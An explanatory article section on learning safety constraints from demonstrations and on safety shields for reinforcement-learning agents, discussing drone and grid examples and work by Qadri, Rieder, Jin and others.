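In a test on a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the inferred constraints matched the true ones except where the demonstrators had no reason to break them. For example, the inference missed a rule against diagonal moves up and to the left, because the goal was on the right and such moves would have been rare even without the rule. This gap could matter for a learner with a different goal, since demonstrations provide little information about hazards in places where the demonstrators didn't want to go.

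A second test used 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had first estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing the empty space. The program correctly inferred from the later walks that there was an obstacle in the middle, but it missed part of the obstacle and wrongly marked three free cells.

This procedure is well suited to a changed environment because it infers constraints from the difference between old and new behaviour. A drone with a model of how people usually cross a park could infer from their detours that a tree has fallen. But the procedure needs demonstrations that never break the constraint. If one person climbs over the trunk, the procedure can no longer mark the cells they crossed as forbidden.

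Whether an inferred constraint helps in another place depends on its form. A constraint that forbids a particular cell applies only to the original grid. In the 9 by 9 test, some cells also had a colour, and the program could forbid every cell of that colour. This constraint would still make sense in a grid where the coloured cells were elsewhere. Somebody has to list the possible features beforehand, just as the designer of a Gaussian process has to choose its inputs.

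### Several tasks, different brakes

Demonstrations of several tasks help to distinguish what is forbidden from what was merely out of the way. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe a method that Kim and colleagues published in 2023 for demonstrators with different goals but the same hazards. The program repeatedly trains a policy for each task under its current guess at the constraint, then picks the constraint that penalises these policies most compared with the demonstrators. The constraint gradually covers the rewarding things that the demonstrators could have done but didn't. With more starting points and destinations, the demonstrators cross more of the free space, so the program is less likely to forbid it by mistake.

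Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, such a method finds every state from which the demonstrator could no longer have avoided a tree, which is a larger set than the trees themselves. In the first section's terms, this set is everything outside the demonstrator's safe set.

The argument is simple. A demonstrator who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting one is inevitable. "Avoid the trees" and "avoid every state in which a collision is inevitable" therefore permit exactly the same behaviour, and no number of perfect demonstrations can distinguish them. The learner forbids the states that an unconstrained policy would visit and the demonstrator never does, so it ends up with the larger set. (The proof assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour varies enough to reach every safe state. Several tasks make this more realistic.)

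Qadri and colleagues checked this with a simulated car and a round obstacle. One version of the car could speed up and turn strongly, while the other had less than half as much control. For each, they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and computed the true set of hopeless states by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, as in the fan experiment. The learned constraints resembled these sets and were larger for the sluggish car. For the nimble car, the constraint was almost the same as the obstacle, and they note that earlier research often used nimble systems. This may be why the method seemed to simply recover obstacles.

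An inferred constraint thus reflects the demonstrator's braking ability as well as the positions of the trees. Qadri and colleagues analyze what happens when a different robot trains a new policy under such a constraint. If the demonstrator was very nimble, the constraint covers little more than the obstacle, so the new robot can add its own margin. A nimble robot that inherits a constraint from a sluggish one avoids states it could safely use. A sluggish robot that inherits one from a moderately nimble robot is also too cautious, because it must avoid every state from which it would be forced into the inherited forbidden set. In the tree example, a drone that brakes at 4 m/s² and inherits the forbidden states of the 5 m/s² drone has to react at 14.9 m, though 14.5 m would be enough.

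None of these transfers causes a collision, provided the obstacles stay where they are and some policy satisfies the inherited constraint. A drone that inherits a forbidden set takes its own braking ability into account when it plans how to stay out of that set. The earlier warning about copied margins applies to a drone that starts braking only at the edge of the copied 12 m margin, which is too late if its brakes are weaker than the original drone's.

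Excessive caution can still prevent a flight. If the inherited sets around two trees overlap, the new drone finds no way between them, even if it could easily fly through. The constraint learned in the experiment also applied to only one obstacle in one place, because a state was the car's position and heading.

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the obstacles themselves by collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each robot, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. They have not tested this method. When the sets of forbidden states are nested, the result can fit the obstacles no more tightly than the constraint learned from the most nimble robot. If that robot needs 12 m to stop, the result will still treat some of the free space within 12 m of the tree as part of the tree.

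Research on rewards has gone further in this direction. Prior work has shown that a learner can infer a reward that transfers to new dynamics if it sees demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations this requires. The method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then asks for demonstrations under whichever dynamics would reduce its uncertainty most. Its guarantee holds for transfer to any dynamics, but only for rewards. If a similar method worked for constraints, a designer could choose which drones to record instead of recording them all.

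### Shields built from a rule and a model

To build a shield, a designer can specify a rule, such as "never collide", separately from a model of the dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state. A program combines the two into a table of permitted actions. If the model changes, the program can compute a new table from the same rule.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation. The risk of an action $a$ in state $s$ over the next $h$ steps is

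$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1),$$

where $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the probability of breaking the rule from the next state $s'$ if the agent takes the safest actions from then on. The shield blocks the action if its risk exceeds a threshold that the user picks. If every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the safest one.

In a hypothetical example, a drone that keeps its speed has a 10% chance of drifting into a state with a risk of 0.3, and otherwise runs no risk. The total risk is 0.03, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits the action. If wind raises the chance of drifting to 30%, the risk rises to 0.09, and the shield should block the action. But unless someone updates the probabilities in the model, the shield still calculates 0.03 and permits it.

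Such an error is hard to spot in a table with thousands of entries, so Rieder and colleagues summarise the shield as a set of small decision trees. In their example, an agent at position 3 approaches an object at position 7 and may only brake, because the object is less than 5 m away. Another tree shows that the agent would otherwise move to position 5, from which even braking would lead to a collision within two steps. The explanation describes the model even if the model is wrong, but an engineer who reads "5 m" can at least ask whether the brakes are still good enough for that distance.

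### When a new obstacle blocks the learned route

A shield can keep an agent safe in a changed environment but prevent it from ever finishing its task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this problem in grids of 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 cells. The agent first learned a route with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that trains an agent in both the environment and a model of it. The researchers then put new obstacles across the route.

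Without a shield, the agent followed its old route into an obstacle. With an ordinary shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop, it halted in front of the obstacle and stayed there. The predictive shield checks whether the agent's preferred actions are safe for the next $N$ steps. If they aren't, the method makes a temporary copy of the learned values for nearby cells and revises it by simulating moves on the model, with the shield correcting every unsafe move. The agent then chooses its next move from the revised values, and the shield checks that move again before the agent makes it.

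In a second test, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. The table gives the number of steps each method took, divided by the fewest possible and averaged over several starting cells.

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dyna-Q without a shield | Collided | Collided |
| Dyna-Q, retrained in the new grid | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Shield that stops | Never arrived | 1.00 |
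| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | Never arrived | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.05 | 1.05 |

One step of look-ahead was enough to find a way around the new obstacles without retraining. A second step of look-ahead shortened the path slightly but raised the computing time in that test from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. The shield that stops the agent did best at the gate because waiting happened to be the right choice. Jin and colleagues point out that if the gate stayed closed until step 7 or later, going around would be better, but this shield would keep the agent waiting.

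The agent is provably safe with any look-ahead, because it only makes moves that the shield has verified. The proof assumes that somebody supplies a correct model of the possible moves, the current safe cells, and a fallback controller that can always keep the agent in those cells. In these tests, only the learned route was out of date, because the shield already had information about the new obstacles.

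The theory allows the safe cells to change at every time step during a run. But each move must lead to a cell from which the fallback controller can still keep the agent safe at the next step. The safety guarantee no longer holds if a gate closes on the agent without warning.

Freely moving obstacles are harder still, because the shield has to allow for every place they might go. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle moving at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid.
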